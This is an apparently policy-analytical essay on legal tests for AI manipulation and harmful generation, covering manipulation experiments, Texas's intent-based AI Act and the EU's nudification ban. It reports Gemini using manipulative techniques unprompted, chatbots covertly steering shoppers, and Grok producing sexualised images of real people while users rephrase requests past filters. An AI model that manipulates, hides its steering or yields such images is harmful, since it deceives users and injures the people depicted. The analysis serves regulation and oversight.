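- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Researchers can therefore measure how often a model uses these techniques separately from their effect on people, and a model may use some of them without being told to.

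The separate score has weaknesses as a test of what a law should forbid. The most common signs were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others, but honest advice often appeals to fear or guilt too. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer, for example, is appealing to fear. False promises and false urgency are much better evidence of deception, so a regulator would do better to count those than to use the total.

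The manipulative techniques also did not reliably work. On public policy, Gemini moved people more than the cards did on most measures, but instructions to manipulate made no significant difference. In finance, where Gemini was most effective overall, the instructions helped strengthen views people already leaned towards, but did not make people more likely to switch funds or invest their bonus. In health, where Gemini was least effective, the instructions did make people more likely to switch supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning others and sowing doubt about someone's surroundings were associated with more. These last results are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so they are weak evidence about any single technique.

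The EU's ban applies only when there is both a technique and a material distortion of behaviour, and the DeepMind results suggest that a regulator could not infer either one from the other. The regulator also could not rely on results from one country or subject area. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and results in one subject area did not reliably predict results in the others.

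### Hiding the sales pitch

Covertness might also be scored separately. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books, 61.2% did.

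Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored book to 40.7%, and the share who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. In another version, participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, and 55.5% still chose one. A regulator who ranked these chatbots only by their effect on choices would therefore treat the labelled one as more dangerous than the one that hid its intent.

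This is a good reason to score covertness separately, and the experiment shows that one way to do it is to ask people afterwards whether they noticed any steering. But such a score would not separate dangerous models from safe ones. Salvi and colleagues tested five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found no significant differences in how many people each one steered. All five could apparently steer people when instructed to. The difference lay in the instruction, which comes from whoever builds the shopping assistant.

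That is a problem for a capability ban in particular, because a capability includes whatever someone can get the model to do. Under such a ban, the relevant figure for Gemini would be the 30.3% it reached when instructed to manipulate, and any model that follows instructions well is likely to produce some manipulation on request. How readily a model manipulates without such instructions is more informative about a product. It is also a better basis for a safeguard condition, because a company can reduce it through training, filters and its own standing instructions.

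It is also hard to show that the shoppers were worse off. People the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. Some people evidently resented the steering, but buying a slightly different novel falls far short of the significant harm that the EU's ban requires.

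### The thresholds that companies use

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in the third version of its safety framework. In the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

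The company can still sell a model that reaches the threshold, but it must first add safeguards, produce a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and have an internal body approve it. In effect, the company has set itself a safeguard requirement that is triggered by a capability. When it judges the remaining risk, it may consider that rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. If a regulator copied this allowance, its standard would weaken whenever a careless competitor released a model.

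Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold using an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The company based its decision mainly on effectiveness because its framework is about harmful outcomes. It concluded that the model was not near the "alert threshold" that would prompt a closer look, but it did not publish a figure for this threshold, so outsiders cannot check how near the model was.

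xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a different test, in which one AI model tries to make another say a codeword within 15 turns without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won only 8% of these games, down from 13% for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model's persuasiveness did not pose significant risks. But losing a word game against another model is poor evidence that a model cannot persuade people, and Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that, taken together, out-persuaded every group of humans in the 2026 experiments.

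### Where a regulator could draw the line

A regulator could turn any of these measurements into a legal threshold. The 5% in the fourth row below is only an illustration.

| Possible threshold | Systems it would catch |
|---|---|
| Changes opinions in most test conversations | All six models in one 2026 test |
| Persuades better than the best group of humans (9.7 points) | Probably most leading models: six of them averaged about 13 points |
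| Can covertly steer shoppers when told to | Probably all five models in the e-book experiment |
| Shows a manipulative technique in over 5% of replies, with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate | Gemini 3 Pro, at 8.8%; there are no comparable figures for the other models |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Not Gemini 3 Pro, by the company's own assessment |

The figures in the first row come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which reports success rates of 82% to 99% in an experiment on reversing attitudes. The models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all have many lawful uses. The first three thresholds would therefore ban nearly the whole market, including the chatbot that raised money for Save the Children.

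Raising the persuasion threshold would not solve this, because a higher threshold would mostly pick out the models that give the most information, and a company could get under it by shortening its chatbot's replies. DeepMind's threshold avoids banning everything because it requires severe harm, but no experiment can measure such harm directly. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, so researchers have to use small stakes such as a bonus of a few pounds. Someone then has to judge what a shift in participants' choices implies for people's savings or health. Paid volunteers who chat for a quarter of an hour may also respond differently from customers who can close the window.

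A more useful threshold would apply to a finished product in the setting where people use it. Suppose a company sells funeral plans through a chatbot. A regulator could have people similar to the company's customers use the chatbot, running with the company's actual instructions, and compare their choices with those of people who read a plain description of the plan. The regulator could also check the conversations for false claims, invented deadlines and undisclosed commercial interests, and set a maximum rate for each. The chatbot would fail if it frightened people with made-up price rises, but not just because it explained the plan well.

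This would leave the underlying model on the market, because the test applies to the product and its safeguards. The test would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, which is used in many settings. Its provider would have to choose which subjects, countries and kinds of customer to test, and the DeepMind results suggest that a good result on health advice in Britain would be weak evidence about investment advice in India.

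## Texas: a ban that depends on the developer's intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans several kinds of AI system, and each ban has some requirement of intent. Whether a system is legal therefore often depends on what its developer wanted, which experiments on a chatbot's power to persuade people can't show. The Act applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there.

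### What the Act forbids

The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, contains these prohibitions:

| Section | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.052 | Anyone | Developing or deploying a system to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | "intentionally aims" |
| 552.053 | Government bodies | Scoring people, if the score leads or may lead to unfair treatment or a violation of their rights | "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" |
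| 552.055 | Anyone | Developing or deploying a system to infringe someone's rights under the US Constitution | "sole intent" |
| 552.056 | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Developing or deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully | "with the intent" |
| 552.057(1) | Anyone | Developing or distributing a system to produce child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | "sole intent" |
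| 552.057(2) | Anyone | Developing or distributing a chatbot that has sexual conversations while imitating a child | "intentionally develop or distribute" |

The ban on incitement would apply to an extremist group that sets up a chatbot to talk lonely teenagers into attacking strangers. It would probably not apply to the company whose general model the group used, because that company did not intend to incite violence. It also would not apply to most companies whose chatbots encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. Such a company may have trained its chatbot to agree with people to keep them talking, and the encouragement is a by-product. The EU's ban on manipulation covers an "objective or effect", so a regulator there could at least cite the effect.

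The "sole intent" tests are even harder to meet. Congress's law on lock-breaking tools covers products "primarily designed" for that purpose, but in Texas a second genuine purpose seems to be enough to avoid the ban. An image generator that people also use for birthday cards and shop signs therefore falls outside it, however many unlawful deepfakes it produces. Even the maker of an app for undressing people in photographs might claim that it was also meant for trying on swimwear, and the state would have to show that this was a pretext.

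Intent is much easier to prove under the ban on social scoring, because the government body only has to intend to calculate a score. A city housing office that asks a general chatbot to rate its tenants' reliability from 1 to 10 clearly intends to do that. If the score might lead the office to turn someone down because of unrelated political posts, the office could break the law before rejecting anyone. A private landlord could do the same without violating this section, and so could a state university, which the Act does not count as a government body. The section does not cover the chatbot's developer either, so it works mainly as a use ban.

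The developer of a general chatbot faces the greatest legal risk under section 552.057(2). The developer intends to distribute the chatbot, and if users can get it to imitate a child in a sexual conversation, the attorney general could argue that this is enough for a violation. The developer would reply that "intentionally" also applies to the conversations. A House amendment published by the Texas Legislature referred to systems "capable of engaging" in such conversations. The enacted text instead uses "engages in", which suggests that the ability alone is not enough, but it doesn't specify how often a chatbot must do this.

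### How the state would prove intent

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A victim cannot. An investigation starts with a complaint through the attorney general's website, after which the attorney general may demand:

- descriptions of the system's purpose, intended use, training data, inputs and outputs;
- the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, and its known limitations;
- a description of monitoring and safeguards after release;
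- other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

The company writes most of the descriptions itself, and several need only be "high-level". The metrics may be more revealing. For example, a company that tracked how many nude images its customers made would struggle to claim that its app was for swimwear. The last item could presumably include emails, instructions to engineers and sales material, where evidence of intent is most likely to be.

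If the attorney general concludes that a company has violated the Act, the company gets written notice and 60 days to fix the problem. The state can't sue if the company does so in time, documents how, and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. It is odd to speak of curing an intention, but in practice a company would change or withdraw the product. If the case does reach court, the penalties are:

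- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaching a statement to the attorney general about a cure;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it considers uncurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

The Act does not specify whether violations are counted per system, per user or per conversation. For a chatbot with millions of users, the counting method could matter far more than the penalty for each violation. The state cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed.

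A defendant is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way. Read literally, this rule could protect the maker of a dedicated deepfake app, since its customers make the images. A court would probably reject that reading, because the ban on developing such apps would then have little effect.

A second defence protects a defendant who discovers a violation by following state guidelines or through outside feedback, testing or internal review. Testing includes red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Internal review counts only if the company also substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, so compliance with a framework is not a defence by itself.

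This defence is an awkward fit for bans based on intent, because a company should not need to test its product to find out what it was trying to do. It makes more sense for the chatbot that imitates a child, or for a large company whose managers don't know what one team is doing. It also removes a reason to avoid testing, since a bad result could otherwise become evidence that the company knew about the problem and continued anyway. But the wording has a serious gap. It requires the company to discover the violation but does not mention fixing it, so a company could apparently ignore what it found and still have a defence.

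### How lawmakers narrowed the first bill

The Act began as a much broader bill. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, introduced it in December 2024, and Fortune (2025) described a "furious battle" over it the following month. The bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems' impact every year. It copied much of the EU's wording on manipulation, including "the objective or the effect". Its ban on social scoring also covered private companies, and applied even if no one was treated unfairly.

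The bill also contained a capability ban, which would have prohibited developing or deploying any system that "is capable of producing" child sexual abuse images or unlawful deepfakes. Taken literally, this would have covered many general image generators, even ones with effective filters, if someone could still get the underlying model to produce such an image. But the bill exempted many open-source developers and small businesses, so a three-person company selling a dedicated deepfake app could have avoided the ban. The ban would have been hardest on large companies with general products and would have missed some of the people most likely to want the images.

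Capriglione's narrower bill of March 2025, an early version of *H.B. No. 149*, dropped the duties for high-risk systems, limited the ban on social scoring to government bodies and replaced "capable of producing" with "sole intent". It still banned systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices, but the enacted text omits this ban. The Act's ban on manipulation therefore does not cover a chatbot that frightens an elderly customer into buying a funeral plan, unless the chatbot also encourages self-harm, violence or crime.

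Two other changes weakened the final Act. The March version required courts to consider marketing materials and terms of use when they assessed the purpose of a system for making unlawful sexual images. Dropping this requirement may matter little in practice, because a court can still consider marketing as ordinary evidence of intent. The March version also limited the testing defence to a defendant who "discovers and cures" a violation, and loosening that condition is harder to justify.

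The House passed the bill in April 2025 and the Senate in May, and the governor signed it on 22 June, according to Plural Policy's *HB 149*. Texas Policy Research had advised lawmakers to vote against even this narrower bill, according to its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. The Act retains one trace of the first bill in its presumption that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

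### Is intent the right test?

The best argument for an intent test is that developers can know in advance whether they are complying. A company knows what it is trying to build, but it can't predict everything users will get a general model to do. Under a capability ban, it might learn it had broken the law only when a user found a new way around its filters. An intent test also places the blame on the person who wants the harm. If the extremist group persuades a teenager to attack someone, it seems fairer to punish the group than a company that didn't know the group existed.

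This argument is weaker when the company does know. Suppose it receives hundreds of reports that its chatbot encourages suicidal users. It could reduce the problem with a filter, but decides not to because the filter would annoy other customers. It does not want anyone to die, so it probably does not "intentionally aim" at suicide. The Act does not define intent, and the attorney general could argue that intent includes carrying on when harm is almost certain. The Act's stated purposes, which include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", would support that reading. But the reading would be strained for the incitement ban, and would hardly help where the Act requires a *sole* intent.

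The other main problem is proving intent. Two companies could release identical image generators, one for illustrators and one for people who want deepfakes of their classmates. Both models would test the same, so an auditor would have to rely on evidence about the companies, and a careful wrongdoer can leave little of it. The UK's offences on image generators reduce this difficulty with a test based on what a reasonable person would conclude, so less depends on the developer's private thoughts.

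An intent test therefore suits dedicated tools, whose design and advertising often reveal their purpose, but it nearly exempts general-purpose models. Texas could have kept its protection for developers who don't know about misuse while requiring them to act once they learn of it.

### Enforcement and the threat of federal preemption

As of early December 2026, Texas does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act. Some enforcement may have happened out of public view, because the Act doesn't require the attorney general to publish notices of violation, and a company that fixes the problem within 60 days avoids a lawsuit.

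The state's biggest case against an AI company relies on other laws. On 23 October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that Paxton's office alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Section 552.052 covers these kinds of harm, but the petition has only two counts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). One is under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the other is under a law on protecting children online. No court has ruled on the allegations.

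A state would have reason to prefer the consumer protection law, because Texas can argue that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety without proving that OpenAI wanted anyone to be harmed. In *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026), Bracewell and Syed explain that a statement can violate this law even if no consumer relied on it. In an earlier case against the gaming platform Roblox, Texas cited a 2009 blog post and argued that it did not have to allege any injury to seek civil penalties.

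Paxton also wants remedies from OpenAI that go well beyond a fine, including blocking minors' access to ChatGPT and having a court-appointed evaluator approve new models. If the court agreed, OpenAI would face something close to a safeguard condition, which the legislature did not put in the Act.

Texas had taken no action over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, when Klibanoff wrote about the OpenAI suit. Users had made pornographic deepfakes with Grok, including some of children, and California's attorney general was investigating. The "sole intent" test would make a Texas case under section 552.057(1) very difficult, because Grok has many other uses. Texas may also have held back for political reasons, since Musk was helping to fund Paxton's campaign for the US Senate.

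Enforcement could soon change. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, won the November election for attorney general (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He and the incoming governor have both promised more industry regulation and consumer protection (Law360, *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*). A more active attorney general would still have to prove intent, though, unless the legislature changed the Act.

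Congress could also override the Texas law. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It would apply to state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech (2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*), so the Texas rules on how government bodies use AI might survive.

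A Senate draft from September would replace state AI laws with a federal law that is stricter in at least one respect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

In a statement attached to the signed copy of *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the Texas governor wrote that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell state agencies to do what was necessary to protect their federal funding. Depending on its wording, such a law might end enforcement of the Act without affecting the case against OpenAI, because the Deceptive Trade Practices Act is not specific to AI.

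## The EU ban on nudification: general systems without adequate safeguards

*Nudification* means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic naked or sexual image. Some apps do little else, but in the winter of 2025–26 people did it with Grok, a general chatbot on a major social network. Those images, which a "sole intent" test would hardly cover, led the EU to amend the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers the dedicated apps and also general systems that readily produce such images and lack adequate safeguards, even if their providers never wanted anyone to make them.

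### The Grok episode

X, Elon Musk's social network, launched a picture-editing feature for Grok on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked the chatbot's public account to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results on X. Users needed no technical skill. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

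The widely reported figure of three million sexualised images in 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok had publicly posted on X and used AI to help classify the sample, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH counted 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Scaling this up gave an estimate of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

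With a random sample that large, chance alone would change the total by only about 30,000 either way. CCDH's estimate that about 23,000 images showed children is less precise, because it rests on roughly a hundred images in the sample. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than sampling error. It included people in underwear or swimwear, and CCDH did not assess whether they had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. The three million figure therefore doesn't measure how many people Grok undressed against their will.

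A separate count appears in The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days | Nine days |
| Images Grok posted | More than 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million, showing men, women or children | At least 1.8 million, showing women |

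The two estimates are closer than they look, since almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women. Either number is large enough to show that ordinary users could get such images easily and repeatedly, which became important in the wording of the ban.

### From "capable of" to missing safeguards

Authorities opened investigations into X soon after the images appeared (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). But EU law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews that there seemed to be a "lacuna in the law". The existing prohibitions in Article 5 were little help. For example, the ban on manipulation covers AI that distorts people's decisions, but a fake nude picture humiliates the person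 in it without steering her decisions.

Lawmakers already had a bill they could use, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025, before the Grok feature existed, to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. In January 2026, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudification, and a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

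By February, Spain had proposed a new prohibition in the Council, where national governments negotiate. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records their first reactions. Belgium supported Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the bill, and was waiting for advice from the Council's lawyers. Slovenia was also supportive but warned against duplicating existing EU law. Finland opposed complicating the bill with new prohibitions, because companies needed to know well before August 2026 which rules would apply to them. The EU wanted to finish the bill before August because the high-risk duties it postponed were due to start that month (Soares, *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*), so there was little time to argue about wording.

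Ireland wanted to prohibit systems that "enable the generation" of such material, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Its caution made sense, because that wording, read literally, would ban a capability and could have covered most powerful image generators.

The law firm A&O Shearman's April briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the Council's and Parliament's texts as targeting AI systems "capable of generating, manipulating or reproducing" the images. This is the firm's paraphrase, and by its account neither text banned a system for its capability alone. Both applied only if the tool's purpose was to make such images, or if this misuse was reasonably foreseeable because of the tool's functions and insufficient guardrails.

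Parliament's committees approved their version on 18 March by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions (Statement, *EU crackdown on 'nudify' apps*, 2026). The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. It banned supplying a system for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and it also covered deployers (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July.

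In the final wording, the prohibitions cover a system that "generates or manipulates" the material. The word "capabilities" appears only in a list of features that can make this outcome foreseeable. Unlike Texas, the EU kept general-purpose systems within the ban but gave their providers a way to comply.

### Which images count

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material. In Osborne Clarke's text, the material must show an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without that person's explicit consent. The consent must be for that particular generation or manipulation, so agreeing to a nude photo shoot does not count as consent to AI variations on the photographs.

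The ban probably doesn't cover a crude cartoon, because it isn't realistic, or a picture of an invented adult whom nobody could identify. It probably doesn't cover a picture of a real colleague in a bikini either, since that shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. A substantial share of CCDH's three million images may therefore be of a kind the new ban permits, however degrading their subjects find them.

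Paragraph 1b exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity. This lets a photographer use AI to correct the colours in a nude portrait, but it may create a loophole for face-swapping. If someone puts a colleague's face on an actor in a pornographic video, the bodies are no more exposed than before and the activity is the same. A regulator could answer that the system has generated a new video of the colleague, and that paragraph 1b limits only the meaning of manipulation. This seems the better reading, because the other would exempt some of the images most likely to ruin someone's reputation.

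Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive. It has no exception for consent, and paragraph 1b does not apply to it. The material does not have to show a real child. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting such material, includes realistic images of fictional children among the problems the new rules address.

Point (bb) allows a "without right" defence where national law provides one. INHOPE explains that this can cover some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. Without the defence, a tester who gets a system to produce this material while checking compliance may commit an offence. Testing for point (ba) is easier because adult volunteers can consent to the use of their own photographs. If an image editor undresses a volunteer on request, it would probably do the same to someone who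 had not consented.

### When supplying a system is unlawful

Paragraph 1a narrows both bans. A company may not place a system on the market or put it into service if either of these conditions applies:

- Generating or manipulating the forbidden material is the system's *intended purpose*.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification, *and* the system lacks adequate safeguards.

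The first condition is a purpose ban. It depends on the provider's own documents, so a violation is easy to prove when a company advertises nudification but hard when it words those documents more carefully.

The second condition concerns safeguards. To use it, a regulator has to establish several things, including that the outcome is foreseeable because of the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". The word "or" suggests that any one of these can be enough. Foreseeability doesn't depend on what the provider wants. If a model can undress people in photographs and the product lets users upload photographs, it's hard to see how the provider could call the result unforeseeable.

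The outcome must also be reproducible, which presumably excludes a single image that nobody can get again. The Act does not specify a success rate. Image generators give different results each time, so a request might produce a nude picture once in fifty attempts. That still seems reproducible in practice, because a determined user can try fifty times.

The phrase about technical modification makes the condition narrower than a full capability ban, because a provider is not responsible under the condition if users must first make significant technical changes, such as training the model further. Rewording a request does not change the system, so a provider could not use this phrase to excuse filters that fail whenever users avoid certain words.

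Finally, the regulator has to show that the safeguards fall short. The Act requires "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct observed or reported misuse. A provider with a good filter can therefore still break the law if it ignores victims who report that people are getting around it. Texas has no comparable duty.

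If the test had been in force in early January 2026, it would probably have covered Grok. Users could get sexual images by asking for them, although making such images was not the chatbot's declared purpose, and the restrictions came only after a public outcry. The later reports about the separate app are also relevant because the ban applies to systems. If xAI had protected the account on X but not its app, the app could have been unlawful even if both used the same model.

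### A nudify app, a photo editor and an open-weight model

Suppose a website invites visitors to upload a photograph and "see anyone without clothes". Its advertising alone shows its intended purpose, so a regulator could act before anyone uses it. Filters would make no difference, because the first condition has no exception for safeguards.

The owner might add a box for users to tick, confirming that the person in the photograph agrees. The site's stated purpose would then be making *consensual* images, which the Act allows. But users could lie, so the site would probably still fail the second condition. Relabelling the site as a way to try on swimwear might work in Texas, but it would not help under the Act if the site still produced nudes on request.

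A general photo editor is harder to judge. Suppose a company hosts one on its own servers, blocks requests to undress people, checks each finished picture for nudity, and suspends accounts after complaints. The underlying model could still make nudified images, but the company has a good argument that its product is lawful.

Suppose that testers get past the filters in one attempt out of a thousand. Whether the filters "reliably prevent" the images may depend on how often people try to make them. A hundred attempts a day would produce about one image every ten days, while a million would produce about a thousand images a day. The text doesn't specify whether reliability means a low success rate or a small number of victims. A regulator should probably consider both, since a large provider can usually afford better defences. Experiments on refusal training and deployed filters provide some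 evidence of how well such filters hold up in practice.

The company might prefer to block every nude picture based on an uploaded photograph, because that is easier than checking consent. But this would also prevent an adult performer from editing her own pictures, and might hamper a surgeon showing a patient the likely result of breast reconstruction. The ban does not require a complete block, because it allows images to which the person has consented. But the company bears most of the legal risk if its consent checks fail, so it has an incentive to block too much.

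The Act's open-source exemption does not shield developers of open-weight models from the ban. But the ban applies to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only a model's parameters could argue that it has supplied a model and not a system. That argument would be weaker if the download included an interface for editing photographs.

Suppose a hobbyist trains an open-weight image model on pornography, builds an app around it and sells the app as a nudifier. The hobbyist is then the provider of a new system whose intended purpose is unlawful. The model's original developer can argue that its release would not have produced the images without significant technical modification. This defence is good if the hobbyist had to spend weeks adding an ability the model lacked, but poor if the model already had the ability and the hobbyist only had to switch off a built-in filter.

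Many cases would fall in between. The hobbyist could publish the extra training as a small file that other people add to the model with a few clicks, so that only the hobbyist has to do any real work. The Act does not specify whose effort counts. It would make sense to judge the original developer by the system it released and the hobbyist by the altered version, but the developer's position becomes harder to defend once such files are common and easy to find, because the misuse is then clearly foreseeable.

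The duty to correct misuse is also difficult for open-weight developers to meet. A company that hosts an image editor can update it for all users at once, but an open-weight developer can only publish a safer version and hope that people stop using the old one. If the original release could make these images without modification, the developer may have no reliable way to comply afterwards. Releasing a model that never had the ability is the safest course, so open-weight developers would have a reason to remove sexual images from the training data.

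### What "reasonable and adequate" requires

One objection is that companies face very large fines under a standard that the Act doesn't define. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives "safe prompt design" and "abuse detection mechanisms" as examples of safeguards. A company can learn from these examples what kinds of measure to consider, but not how well they have to work. A keyword filter that catches half of all abusive requests is a form of abuse detection, but it clearly shouldn't be enough to meet the standard.

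The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, may help courts interpret the standard. Osborne Clarke says recitals 10 to 15 of the amending regulation explain the changes to Article 5, while Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, recommends reading recitals 10 to 16. But recitals are not binding on their own, so a company's duties depend on the wording of Article 5.

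On the day the ban took effect, the Commission opened a consultation on a draft addition to its guidelines on prohibited practices, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The draft covers both new prohibitions. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, so companies must comply for at least five weeks before the Commission can settle its interpretation. Like the February 2025 guidelines, the addition will not bind courts.

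The criticism of the timing is fair, though the problem is partly a result of how quickly the EU passed the ban. The open wording is easier to defend. If the Act had named a particular filter, as American law named a copy-control technology for video recorders, companies could have installed it and done nothing more, even after users learned to bypass it. A requirement for adequate safeguards can become stricter as safeguards improve.

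The text itself also helps clarify what "reliably" means. It must mean more than occasionally, so a filter that ordinary users can defeat by rephrasing a request should not count as reliable. But it can't mean perfectly, because the Act also requires providers to correct misuse, a requirement that would be unnecessary if a lawful system could never produce a forbidden image. A single forbidden image should therefore not prove a violation, although failing to respond to it might.

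Guidance would be most useful if it defined adequate safeguards in terms that an independent tester could measure. It could specify how many attempts testers should make, how skilled they should be, and how quickly a provider should respond to a report. It could also set a lower tolerance for images of children than for images of adults. Without such details, a provider and a regulator could test the same image editor and reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

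### Users, small firms and app stores

Paragraph 1a prohibits use only where a *deployer* uses the system in order to make the forbidden material, and someone acting privately is not a deployer. The ban on use therefore covers a photographer who undresses a client's picture for a paid job, but apparently not a schoolboy who does the same to a classmate's picture at home. This is narrower than some news reports suggest. Stanciuc, for example, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose.

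Such a case would depend on other laws, which vary between countries. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, points out in *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* that non-consensual sexual deepfakes were not yet a separate offence in Germany, although the justice ministry was drafting a bill. The EU is also revising its directive on child sexual abuse. INHOPE reports that a provisional deal from June 2026 addresses AI systems specially designed or adapted to produce abuse material, but EU countries would still have to put the revised rules into national law. The UK has chosen to criminalise making or supplying such image generators.

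AlgorithmWatch puts much of the responsibility on platforms. It wants the Commission to act faster and impose substantial fines on platforms that neglect their duties. It also wants lawmakers to examine whether victims are entitled to compensation when a platform doesn't remove images quickly enough. Compensation would be a useful addition to the AI Act, because a fine paid to a public authority doesn't help the victim.

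The maximum fines are the same as for the other bans in Article 5, but Jarovsky explains that for small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, not the higher. A nudify app with yearly sales of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. Its owner might treat that as a business expense, and losing access to customers would probably matter more.

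This may be why the Commission also approached the companies that help people find these apps. An anonymous developer outside Europe could ignore a regulator's letter, but would find it harder to replace an app store. When the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked the companies whether nudify apps were available or spreading through their services and what they had done about it.

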